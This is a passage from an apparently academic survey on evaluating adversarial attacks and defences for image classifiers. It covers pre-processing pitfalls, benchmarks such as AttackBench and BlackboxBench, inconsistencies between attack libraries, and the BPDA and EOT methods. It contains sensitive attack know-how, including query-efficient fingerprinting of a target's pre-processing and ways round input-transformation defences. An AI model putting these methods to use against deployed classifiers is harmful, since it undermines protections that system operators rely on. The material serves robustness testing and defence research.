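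After normalisation, pixel values no longer run from 0 to 1. With the usual ImageNet settings, where the red channel has a mean of 0.485, black becomes −2.12 and white becomes 2.25 in that channel. A tester who still clips to between 0 and 1 turns black into a red value of about 124 out of 255. That change is more than 15 times the budget of 8, so the attack looks far stronger than it is.

PNG and JPEG files hold whole numbers, but most attacks produce fractional values such as 120.37. Sitawarin and colleagues observe that earlier black-box attacks did not account for this. Rounding should come after the search and before scoring, so that the classifier labels a picture an attacker could really send. If the attack rounds after every step, rounding erases any step smaller than half a level, and the search can stop making progress.

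The effect of rounding depends on the attack. FGSM at 8/255 moves most values by exactly eight levels, so its images need little or no rounding. Rounding does more damage to the minimal changes of the Carlini-Wagner attack, because it removes any part of them below half a level. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* describes a post-processing step for such cases, which searches for an image with whole-number pixel values that is still adversarial and close to the original.

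Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can also push an image outside the budget. If a tester shortens ε = 8/255 to 0.03, each pixel can change by up to 7.65 levels, and a change of 7.65 rounds to 8, which exceeds the stated budget. This can't happen with ε = 8/255 and a whole-number original, because the limits on each pixel are then whole numbers.

### What happens when an attack ignores resizing

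*Preprocessors Matter!* measures how much weaker a black-box attack is when it treats the whole pipeline as just a network. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 5,000 queries per picture and only the predicted label as feedback. They tested four attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, a more advanced version of it. They tuned each attack's settings separately for every pre-processing step, so poor settings can't explain the results. They scored each attack by the average $L_2$ size of its changes to the original, full-size pictures, with smaller changes meaning a stronger attack.

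These are their results for untargeted HopSkipJump:

| Step before the network | Attack ignores the step | Attack accounts for the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Cropping causes a loss because the attack spreads its changes over the whole picture, but the border pixels never reach the network. Changes there add to the distance without affecting the network's output. If $N$ pixels carry equal changes and only $n$ of them reach the network, the total distance is $\sqrt{N/n}$ times larger than necessary. For the crop, this factor is 256/224, or 1.14, which gives a predicted distance of 4.1 against a measured 4.2. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21, so the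 factor is 4.57 and the predicted distance is 16.5, the same as the measured figure.

To avoid the waste, the Bypassing Attack first shrinks or crops the picture itself. It sends this small version to the system, whose own resizing or cropping then has nothing left to do, and any ordinary attack can run on it. Afterwards it looks for the full-size picture closest to the original that shrinks to the adversarial small one. For a crop, this means pasting the altered centre back into the untouched border. Resizing is a linear operation, $x_m = Mx_o$, so the answer has a closed form:

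$$x_o^{\text{adv}} = x_o + M^{+}\big(x_m^{\text{adv}} - x_m\big),$$

where $x_o$ is the full-size picture, $x_m$ the small one, and $M^{+}$ the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which picks the smallest change that has the required effect. Bilinear resizing averages four pixels to make one. If all four have equal weight, the attack must change each of them by the full amount, which doubles the distance. With unequal weights it costs less, and this probably explains why the result is 6.0 and not 3.7.

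Rounding and JPEG compression need another method, because their output can take only certain values and the attack can't search freely among them. Sitawarin and colleagues bias the random queries towards changes that remain after rounding or compression.

An outside attacker would first have to discover which pre-processing steps the system uses, but this takes few queries. The attacker finds two pictures that differ by one level in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. They then guess a pre-processing step and alter both pictures in ways that this step would erase. The labels stay the same if the guess is right, and at least one is likely to flip if it is wrong. On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository, identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, identifying the JPEG quality took 70, and identifying one of the common resizing set-ups took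 49. An unrestricted search over sizes from 200 to 800 pixels took 632. The attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of pictures.

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the pre-processing right matters more than using a stronger attack. Their results strongly support this for resizing. With bilinear resizing, the weakest attack that accounted for the resizing needed a change of 9.1, while the best attack that ignored it needed 25.5. In a separate test that extended beyond 10,000 queries, the attack that ignored resizing levelled off without catching up. The claim is too strong for cropping, because HopSkipJump still did better when it ignored the crop (4.2) than the Sign-OPT attack did when it accounted for it (5.8).

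Combinations of pre-processing steps are harder to attack. When the system resized images from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and applied JPEG compression, a targeted attack needed 283.1 if it ignored these steps and 153.7 if it accounted for them. The same attack needed 19.1 with no pre-processing. The gap between 153.7 and 19.1 may reflect the limits of this particular attack more than any real protection.

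Resizing can also create a weakness. An image-scaling attack builds a large image that becomes a visibly different one when the system shrinks it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combines this with an attack on the classifier, using only predicted labels, and reports that most existing defences against scaling attacks do not work against the combination.

### One JPEG step, two roles

An operation such as JPEG compression can be part of the routine data preparation that every system needs, or a defence added to stop attacks. JPEG compression removes fine detail within small blocks of the image, and much of an adversarial change is fine detail. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) treats compression as a routine step that researchers often overlook, and warns that it can greatly weaken adversarial examples. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) tests it as a defence, along with reduced colour precision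 and median smoothing. Most of the black-box attacks failed even at the mildest settings. The paper's explanation is that attacks such as the Boundary Attack stop just after the label changes, so a small disturbance changes it back.

In the ResNet-18 results, that protection largely depends on the attack ignoring compression. JPEG raises the necessary change from 3.6 to 9.2 when the attack ignores compression, but when the attack accounts for it, the figure falls to 1.5, less than half of what the attack needed without compression. For QEBA, a targeted attack, JPEG raises the figure from 19.1 to 52.7, but accounting for compression brings it back down to 21.0, removing nearly all the apparent protection.

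ART separates preprocessing from preprocessing defences only loosely. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* lists `preprocessing` and `preprocessing_defences` as separate arguments, but `preprocessing` accepts either a pair of numbers or a preprocessor object. JPEG compression is available as such an object, so a user could pass it through either argument. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* gives JPEG compression a default quality of 50 and an expected input range of 0 to 1 or 0 to 255, so it has to run before the images are normalised.

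The role determines what the tester should compare. For example, a photo site might compress every upload at quality 80, and its owner might later add a second pass at quality 50 to stop attacks. The first pass belongs in both the base classifier and the defended one. If the tester leaves it out of the base classifier, the defence's measured benefit will include protection that the site already had. The second pass belongs only in the defended classifier. Both passes have to be inside the attack target, because compression that runs before the attack can't affect the attacker's changes.

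## The attack module: access to the classifier, effort and faulty code

Once the pre-processing is included in the attack target, the tester has to decide what information the attack can get from the target and how many times it can query it. Both choices can change the result. So can the attack's code, because libraries offer attacks that share a name but perform very differently.

### Five levels of access

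In the earlier three-class example, a picture of a cat had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship. An attack could ask for any of these answers:

| Access | Answer for the cat picture | An attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Right | ManiGen |
| Label | Cat | Boundary Attack |
| Scores | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | Square Attack |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | Carlini-Wagner, to compute its loss |
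| Gradients | 3,072 numbers per class | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner |

The logits determine the scores, the scores determine the label, and the label shows whether the classifier was right. An attacker who has the gradients normally has the parameters too, and can compute all of these.

Exact scores reveal almost as much as logits. The logarithm of 0.67/0.24 is about 1, which is the gap between the cat and dog logits, and the same calculation works for any pair of classes. Rounding removes this information when one logit is far above the rest, because a service that rounds to two decimals then returns 1.00 for its class and 0.00 for all the others.

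The test-bed of Liu and colleagues enforces these levels by sending each attack only the output it needs, so ManiGen can't use forbidden information even by mistake. Besides the one bit it receives per query, ManiGen also needs the classifier's training images to train its autoencoder.

### How ART checks access

ART has separate classes for prediction and for gradients. In version 1.0, Nicolae and colleagues gave the basic `Classifier` class a `predict` method, which is enough for black-box attacks. The `ClassifierGradients` class adds two methods for white-box attacks. `loss_gradient` returns the gradient of the training loss, which FGSM and PGD use. `class_gradient` returns a gradient for each class's logit or probability, for attacks that define their own loss, such as Carlini-Wagner.

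The current Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has the same division under new names, with `predict` in `BaseEstimator` and `loss_gradient` in `LossGradientsMixin`. In `art.attacks`, each attack has a list of requirements, and `is_estimator_valid` checks whether a classifier meets them. A tester who can only send pictures to a remote service can wrap it in the toolbox's `BlackBoxClassifier` class, which needs little more than a prediction function. The wrapped object has no gradient methods, so it can't meet PGD's requirements.

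This check covers which methods exist, not how much information they return. The prediction function in `BlackBoxClassifier` returns a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other. The Square Attack also relies on `predict`, so it could probably run on this object. But the gap between the top two scores would stay at 1 until the label changed, so the search would have nothing to guide it, and the tester would see a weak attack with no error message.

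ART can also run white-box attacks such as PGD on a black-box target. When the attack requests a gradient, a wrapper called `QueryEfficientBBGradientEstimation` returns an estimate based on a set number of predictions, so each PGD step may need many queries.

### Why equal iterations are not equal effort

An iteration is one turn of an attack's main loop, and the computation it takes depends on the attack. This computation is counted in forward passes, which turn a picture into logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients. For 100 iterations, PGD takes about 100 of each, or 500 of each with five random restarts. Carlini-Wagner takes 2,000 of each if it runs 100 iterations in each of 20 rounds of search for its constant $c$. The Boundary Attack takes roughly 100 forward passes and no backward passes for 100 iterations.

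Liu and colleagues gave ManiGen and Carlini-Wagner equal iteration counts, but this doesn't make the effort equal. A ManiGen iteration uses one forward pass through the classifier, while a Carlini-Wagner iteration uses a forward and a backward pass. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the iteration limit applies to each round of the search for $c$ or to all rounds together. ManiGen also needs a lot of computation before its first iteration, since the CIFAR-10 autoencoder trains for 100 passes over 50,000 pictures.

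Even for the same attack, the computation in one iteration can differ between implementations. Carlini and Wagner's original code used the Adam optimiser. ART's version uses gradient descent with a line search, which repeatedly halves or doubles the step size to find a good value, so one iteration can include several trial steps.

Stopping rules also matter, because the Square Attack can stop as soon as the label changes, whereas Carlini-Wagner keeps looking for a smaller change to the image. If a tester averages queries only over the images on which an attack succeeded, an attack that fails on every difficult image can look very efficient. A fair report therefore gives the success rate next to the number of queries, and counts forward and backward passes separately.

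### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

The natural measure for a fixed-budget attack such as PGD is its success rate at that budget. For a smallest-change attack such as Carlini-Wagner or ManiGen, the natural measure is the size of the change to the image.

Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy. Both attacks reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ManiGen reduced it to 1.5% on STL10, so these results hardly distinguish the attacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ManiGen sometimes makes larger changes, but show this only with sample pictures. Without measured distances between the original and altered pictures, a reader can't tell whether ManiGen does better against a defence because it searches better or because it alters the pictures more.

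A curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ puts both kinds of attack on the same scale. Let $d_x$ be the smallest successful change that an attack finds for image $x$, with $d_x = 0$ if the classifier is already wrong and $d_x = \infty$ if the attack fails. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of images with } d_x > \varepsilon .$$

The attack success rate is $1-\rho(\varepsilon)$ when counted over all test images, including those the classifier already got wrong. A smallest-change attack gives the whole curve in one run, whereas a fixed-budget attack gives one point per run, so the tester has to repeat it at several values of $\varepsilon$ or search for the smallest value that works on each image.

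Some libraries change whether an attack works within a fixed perturbation budget or searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. ART has an option that repeats FGSM with larger and larger budgets until the label changes. Its $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner works within a fixed $\varepsilon$, unlike the original, so a tester who compares the two is comparing different procedures.

### AttackBench: a shared limit on passes

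*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a test-bed that compares gradient-based attacks at equal computational effort. It tested 102 implementations of untargeted attacks, taken from the attack authors' original code and from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library (AdvLib).

Cinà and colleagues used nine classifiers. The five for CIFAR-10 were an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two with different forms of adversarial training, and one with a defence that obscures gradients. The four for ImageNet were an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. They tested on all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 from ImageNet. They left out some weak implementations on ImageNet to reduce computation. Their counts of implementations and models come to 650 runs, but they report 815.

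AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It wraps the classifier in an object that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction for every further query and a zero gradient for every gradient request. The attack's code keeps running without an error but can't make progress, so Cinà and colleagues can limit an attack without editing its code.

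The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found at any point in the search, whereas some libraries return the last image even if an earlier one was better. The scores are therefore based on the best image each search found, and someone who uses the library directly may get a worse one.

Fixed-budget attacks have to divide the 2,000 passes among ten values of $\varepsilon$, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each. AttackBench doubles $\varepsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the range with a binary search. This is a reasonable way to find the smallest successful change, but a tester interested only in $\varepsilon = 8/255$ could use all 1,000 steps at that value.

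Running time can also differ when the number of passes is about the same. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under $L_\infty$, the original code for an attack called APGD took 712 seconds for 1,896 passes per image, while AdvLib's version took 264 seconds for 1,990.

### The optimality score

AttackBench first combines all the attacks into an imaginary best attack. For each image, it takes the smallest change that any of them found. It then measures the area under each attack's curve of robust accuracy, from zero up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the best attack has fooled the classifier on every image. If $A$ is the area for the attack under test and $A^*$ the area for the best attack, the score on one classifier is

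$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is accuracy on clean images. The printed formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ instead, which must be a mistake because that value is zero for the best attack. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0 means that within $\varepsilon_0$ it fooled the classifier on none of the images the classifier had originally got right. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality and its average over several classifiers global optimality.

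The area under the curve equals the average of $d_x$ over the images, with values above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose four correctly classified images have best distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels out of 255, and an attack needs 2, 2 and 4 levels for the first three but fails on the last. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, $A^* = 2.5$ and $A = 3$, so the attack's score is $(4-3)/(4-2.5)$, or 0.67.

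Now suppose the last image needs 40 levels instead of 4, and the attack still fails on it. The score rises to $(40-12)/(40-11.5)$, or 0.98, although the attack did no better on any image. One very robust image can therefore push up every attack's score. The score is useful for ranking attacks on the same images, but a value such as 90% has no simple meaning on its own.

The imaginary best attack is also limited by the attacks it combines. All of them use gradients, so if a defence misleads them all, even the highest-scoring attack could find changes much larger than the true smallest ones.

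### Which attacks came first

These are the top attacks by global optimality:

| Distance | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| $L_1$ | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD |
| $L_2$ | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| $L_\infty$ | APGD, targeted version | 97.6% | APGD, targeted version |

$L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. APGD, part of the standard attack set AutoAttack, is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD look for the smallest change. APGD did well even though it is a fixed-budget attack and had to divide its passes among ten budgets.

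No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found. The fastest attacks could also be unreliable. Under $L_0$, an attack called VFGA used about 400 passes on CIFAR-10 and fooled the classifiers on 94.4% of images, but it fooled them on only 63.6% of images on ImageNet.

An attack can also do well on almost every classifier and fail on one. AdvLib's version of FAB, a smallest-change attack, scored between 96.6% and 98.4% under $L_\infty$ on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, but 0.6% on the network that obscures its gradients. It still fooled that network on 99.9% of images, but only with much larger changes than other attacks needed, so the success rate without a limit on $\varepsilon$ would not have revealed the failure.

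### The same attack in different libraries

The Carlini-Wagner attack under $L_2$, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, gave these results:

| Library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 999 | 999 | 96.0% |
| Foolbox | 780 | 780 | 95.8% |
| CleverHans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 95.5% |
| ART | 475 | 1,524 | 84.8% |
| TorchAttacks | 201 | 201 | 65.3% |

Cinà and colleagues found that some code for this attack computes the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracts them, which takes two backward passes instead of one. This could explain ART's high number of backward passes. TorchAttacks used only a fifth of its allowance, probably because of its default settings or stopping rule.

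The differences can be larger on a defended network. On the CIFAR-10 network that combines adversarial training with data augmentation, Foolbox's version fooled the network on every image and ART's on only 61.2%, with no limit on the size of the change. A tester who used only ART might wrongly conclude that the defence had protected the other 38.8%.

No library was best in every case. On the same network under $L_2$, PGD scored 94.9% in TorchAttacks and 29.4% in AdvLib with almost the same number of passes, but under $L_\infty$, AdvLib's PGD scored 95.9%.

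As mentioned earlier, the original APGD scored 90.9% under $L_1$ and ART's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to restarts. ART starts from five random points by default and the original from one, so ART's version can run out of passes before it tries smaller budgets. The gap would then reflect a poor default for AttackBench rather than a bug. Five restarts could even help a tester who has a single budget and plenty of passes.

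Restarts probably don't explain the whole difference. On the undefended network, ART's APGD scored 95.8% under $L_2$ and 93.2% under $L_\infty$, but only 12% under $L_1$. The 90.9% came from a version of APGD designed for $L_1$, so the comparison is partly between two algorithms.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 follow-up, summarises AttackBench without new experiments. It argues that a certificate of robustness is worth little if it was based on a weak attack. It also credits the 90.9% to AdvLib, which appears to be a mistake, because in the detailed results the original code averages about 91% over the five networks and AdvLib's ordinary APGD about 81%.

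On ImageNet, the original APGD code performed worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 36.2% under $L_2$ and 39.1% under $L_\infty$, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits.

The performance of TorchAttacks' APGD depended on batch size. In batches of 128, it made one forward pass and had a 5.2% success rate against the undefended network, probably from images the network already misclassified. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with one image at a time, it was among the best implementations. Its optimality for the larger batches is listed as 66%, but the formula gives zero for an attack that finds nothing. The low scores of attacks that often fail are therefore less trustworthy than the top rankings.

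Cinà and colleagues promise five programming errors but describe three, all of which make an attack crash:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, a successor to the Boundary Attack, stops if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point.
- TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool, another smallest-change attack, can fail on a batch because of an invalid class number.
- Foolbox's $L_0$ version of FMN, also a smallest-change attack, can fail when it projects the image back into the permitted range.

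Faulty attack code is more dangerous when it runs to the end and finds poor adversarial examples than when it crashes, because the tester may not notice the fault. This happened in DEEPSEC, an earlier test-bed with flawed implementations. Running the same attack from two libraries on a few hundred images is an easy precaution.

### BlackboxBench: an attack made of smaller modules

Cinà and colleagues noticed that nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient and that none of the winners uses a fixed step size. This suggests that both features help, but the attacks also differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of one feature, a tester has to change only that feature.

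Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, made this possible for black-box attacks. They divide attacks that query the target into four blocks:

1. Initialisation chooses the first image.
2. The query block sends an image to the target and receives a label or scores.
3. The perturbation block proposes a change.
4. The acceptance block decides whether to keep it.

The last three blocks repeat until the attack finishes. In the acceptance block, the Boundary Attack keeps a step only if the image is still misclassified, while the Square Attack keeps a recoloured square only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes. Label-based and score-based attacks need separate versions of the blocks, because label-based attacks normally start from a misclassified image and score-based attacks from a correctly classified one.

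Transfer attacks, which work on a surrogate model without querying the target, use a different set of blocks that transform the image, calculate a gradient, choose a direction from it, and take a step. A contributor can add a method by writing only the new block, and a configuration file combines blocks from different methods.

Zheng and colleagues combined 15 transfer attacks into 98 pairs and tested them on ImageNet. Pairs usually did better than single attacks. SIA, which applies many different transformations to an image, was the strongest single untargeted attack. Pairs that included SIA had an average success rate of 75.1%. The best of them reached 78.5% by adding a simple method that averages the logits of several separately trained surrogates. The more advanced methods that sample many variants of one surrogate were stronger alone but worked less well with SIA. Zheng and colleagues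 suggest that those variants perform poorly on heavily transformed images. So the blocks of an attack can interact, just as attacks and defences do, and combining the strongest blocks doesn't always produce the strongest attack.

BlackboxBench covers 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks. For the query-based attacks, it reports the success rate and the average and median number of queries. On these measures, CISA was the best attack that uses only labels, and MCG was the best that uses scores. Both also use surrogate models, and an attacker can compute any number of gradients on a surrogate without querying the target. The query count therefore leaves out much of the attacker's effort, and the threat model is more permissive than that of the Boundary Attack or the Square Attack.

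Some attacks of this kind may even owe most of their success to the surrogate. In *TransferBench*, Brau (2025) tested attacks that build examples on several surrogates and refine them with queries to the target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the refinement brought little or no benefit over baselines without it.

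## Plugging in a defence: new weights, transformed inputs and rejected images

A tester can swap one attack for another without touching the network, because an attack changes only the image, but adding a defence changes the system that receives the image. Some defences keep the base classifier and add something around it. Others replace its parameters, so the classifiers with and without the defence are two networks with the same architecture but different parameters.

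### What each kind of defence replaces

| Defence | What it changes | Does it still use the base classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The network's weights | No, only its architecture |
| Input transformation | The image before it reaches the network | Yes, unless the tester retrains the network on transformed images |
| Detector | The possible answers, which now include "reject" | Yes, unless network and detector train together |
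| Search for each image | The image, through a new computation every time | Usually |

Liu and colleagues gave their adversarially trained networks the same layers as the undefended ones but trained new weights. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network scored 86.2% and the undefended one 89.5%. Even without a defence, two training runs give slightly different networks, so a careful tester would train a second undefended network to see how much of the gap is due to chance.

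Adversarial training also requires a choice of which classifier to attack. Nicolae and colleagues describe ART's `AdversarialTrainer` class, which by default replaces half of each training batch with adversarial examples. Attack objects generate these examples, and each object stores the classifier it attacks. If that classifier is not the one being trained, the adversarial examples are all transferred from another model.

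Like CleverHans, *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) treats every defence as a form of training. Its base class for defences takes a model and a set of training images, and has methods to generate adversarial examples, train and test.

Input transformations can usually share the base classifier, but only if their output matches the network's input shape. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A CIFAR-10 image then has 30,720 values instead of 3,072. The base classifier can't accept it, so the tester has to train a new network.

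Most detectors are separate programs that leave the classifier unchanged. In *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter instead add an "abstain" output to the network and train the classifier and detector jointly. Comparing the result with the base classifier therefore measures the combined effect of the new weights and the option to reject.

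### ART's two switches

In the current Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a transformation is an object of the class `Preprocessor`. The switch `apply_fit` controls whether the classifier uses it in training, and `apply_predict` whether it does so in prediction. The defaults differ between defences:

| Defence | In training | In prediction |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, thermometer encoding | On | On |
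| Feature squeezing (fewer bits per value), spatial smoothing | Off | On |
| Label smoothing, Cutout | On | Off |
| InverseGAN | Off | Off |

If the tester wraps a trained network and never retrains it, the first switch has no effect and all the defences share the same weights. If the tester calls `fit`, the network defended by JPEG compression trains on compressed images, while the one defended by feature squeezing trains on ordinary images. A difference between their scores then reflects the training as well as the transformation.

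Label smoothing softens the training labels and leaves the images unchanged. Its whole effect is in the weights, so there is nothing to plug in at prediction. InverseGAN, which rebuilds an image with a generative network, has both switches off by default. A tester who attached it to a classifier without changing them would apparently be testing only the base classifier. Comparing a few outputs with and without the defence would reveal this.

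The class also has a method called `estimate_gradient`, which white-box attacks need because many transformations have no useful gradient.

### BPDA: a gradient for a rounding step

Let $g$ be the transformation, $f$ the network and $u = g(x)$ the transformed image. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

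where $J_g(x)$ is the table of slopes of each output value of $g$ with respect to each input value. If $g$ rounds, these slopes are zero nearly everywhere, and so is the product, however steep the network's own gradient is. A step of FGSM or PGD then leaves the image as it was.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, replaces only the table of slopes:

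1. In the forward pass, apply the real transformation and compute the network's output from $g(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $u$, at $u = g(x)$.
3. In the backward pass, use the slopes of a smooth function that resembles $g$.

Many defences are meant to leave a clean image almost unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest smooth substitute is then the identity function, whose table of slopes is the identity matrix. This leaves

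$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Suppose an image has a single pixel, $x = 0.52$, and a defence rounds it to the nearest tenth. For an input $u$, the network's margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one, is $3u - 1.4$. The attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative. It may change the pixel by up to 0.1 and moves it 0.03 per step.

| Step | Pixel | Rounded pixel | Margin with rounding | True slope | BPDA slope | Margin without rounding |
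|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0 | 3 | −0.11 |

With the true slope, the pixel stays at 0.52 and the tester records the image as robust. BPDA uses a slope of 3, so the attack lowers the pixel. The defended margin doesn't change for the first two steps, but at the third the pixel rounds to 0.4 and the label changes.

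The last column shows why the forward pass has to keep the real rounding step. An attack on the base classifier would stop at 0.46, where the margin without rounding is already negative, but the defence rounds 0.46 back up to 0.5, so the image gets its correct label. Athalye and colleagues report that using the smooth substitute in both passes was either useless or many times less effective than using it only in the backward pass. They also say that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because its gradients are approximate.

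ART's `estimate_gradient` uses BPDA with the identity by default. In outline, an attack on a wrapped classifier does this:

```
u      = defence(x)                          # the real transformation
grad_u = gradient of the loss at u
grad_x = defence.estimate_gradient(x, grad_u)  # default: grad_u
```

This is a sensible default for JPEG compression or feature squeezing, but not for every transformation. A defence that mirrors each image from left to right keeps the picture recognisable, but $g(x)$ is no longer close to $x$ pixel by pixel, so the identity assigns each gradient to the wrong side of the image. The attack would run without an error but probably find few adversarial examples. Whoever writes such a defence has to replace the default, or the defence will look stronger than it is.

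For thermometer encoding, ART does replace it. Entry $k$ of an encoding with $l$ levels is 1 if the pixel exceeds $k/l$ and 0 otherwise. The smooth substitute, which comes from Athalye and colleagues, is

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, the slope is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the other four. The 2018 paper says that rounding $\hat\tau$ down gives the real encoding. The correct operation must be rounding up, because the third entry of $\hat\tau$ is 0.36 and has to become 1, but this error doesn't affect the slopes.

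### EOT: a gradient for a random defence

Other defences randomly shift, resize or otherwise alter each image. The gradient for one random alteration may be correct and still be a poor guide for an attack, because the defence will alter the image differently next time.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises an attack for the average over all random draws of a transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

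Let $t$ be a transformation drawn from the distribution $T$. The attack maximises the expected loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

The first equality holds because an expectation is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The approximation replaces the full expectation with $k$ random draws. The attack makes new draws at every step because it could overfit to a fixed set of transformations.

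Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in half of all draws and −1 in the other half. The average is +1, so the attack should raise the pixel. A single draw gives the wrong direction half the time, while an average of ten does so about 5% of the time. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws per step useful against a network that switches off neurons at random. Ten draws require ten times as many passes through the network, which would leave 100 steps instead of 1,000 under AttackBench's limit.

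Some defences need both methods. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits them, a process with no convenient gradient. The attack therefore applies BPDA within each random draw and then averages the results. In ART, the default gradient estimate covers only the BPDA step. Nicolae and colleagues describe a separate wrapper, `ExpectationOverTransformations`, which averages predictions and gradients across draws.

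A random defence can also label the same image differently each time, so the tester has to define a successful attack. If an altered image fools the classifier half the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times will almost certainly succeed at least once, but has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. For two random defences, Athalye and colleagues also reported results under the strict rule that an attack succeeds only if all ten predictions are wrong.

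### Defences that search anew for each image

PixelDefend searches near the submitted image for a version to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Defense-GAN searches the images its generator can produce for the one closest to the submitted image. Both fit into a test-bed like ordinary transformations and can share the base classifier, but each runs a long computation for every image, which the attack has to repeat for every query.

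Differentiating through such a loop may be possible in principle, but the gradient is a product of many factors. Over 200 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round would shrink it to less than a billionth of its size, while a factor of 1.1 would make it almost 200 million times larger. BPDA avoids this problem by skipping the loop in the backward pass.

Athalye and colleagues describe a second method, reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The defended output is then $f(h(z))$, and the attacker can search over $z$ with ordinary gradients. For Defense-GAN, $h$ would be the generator, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and sometimes changes the generator's images, so the method's assumption doesn't always hold.

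If a tester gives every attack the same running time, a slow defence may look more robust than it is. A defence that takes ten times as long per image allows an attack only a tenth of the steps. Athalye and colleagues reject such artificial limits on an attacker's computation.

### How MagNet works

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) combines detectors with a transformation called the reformer. It assumes that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images and that adversarial examples mostly lie outside it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce images from that region well and others badly, so MagNet needs no adversarial examples for training.

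The first type of detector measures the reconstruction error

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

where $ae(x)$ is the autoencoder's output, and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender decides what share of clean images the detector may reject by mistake. The paper says to take the highest threshold that keeps mistakes below this limit, but must mean the lowest, since raising the threshold always reduces false alarms.

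Small adversarial changes may produce only a small reconstruction error. The second type of detector therefore runs the classifier on both $x$ and $ae(x)$ and compares the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$. Its measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

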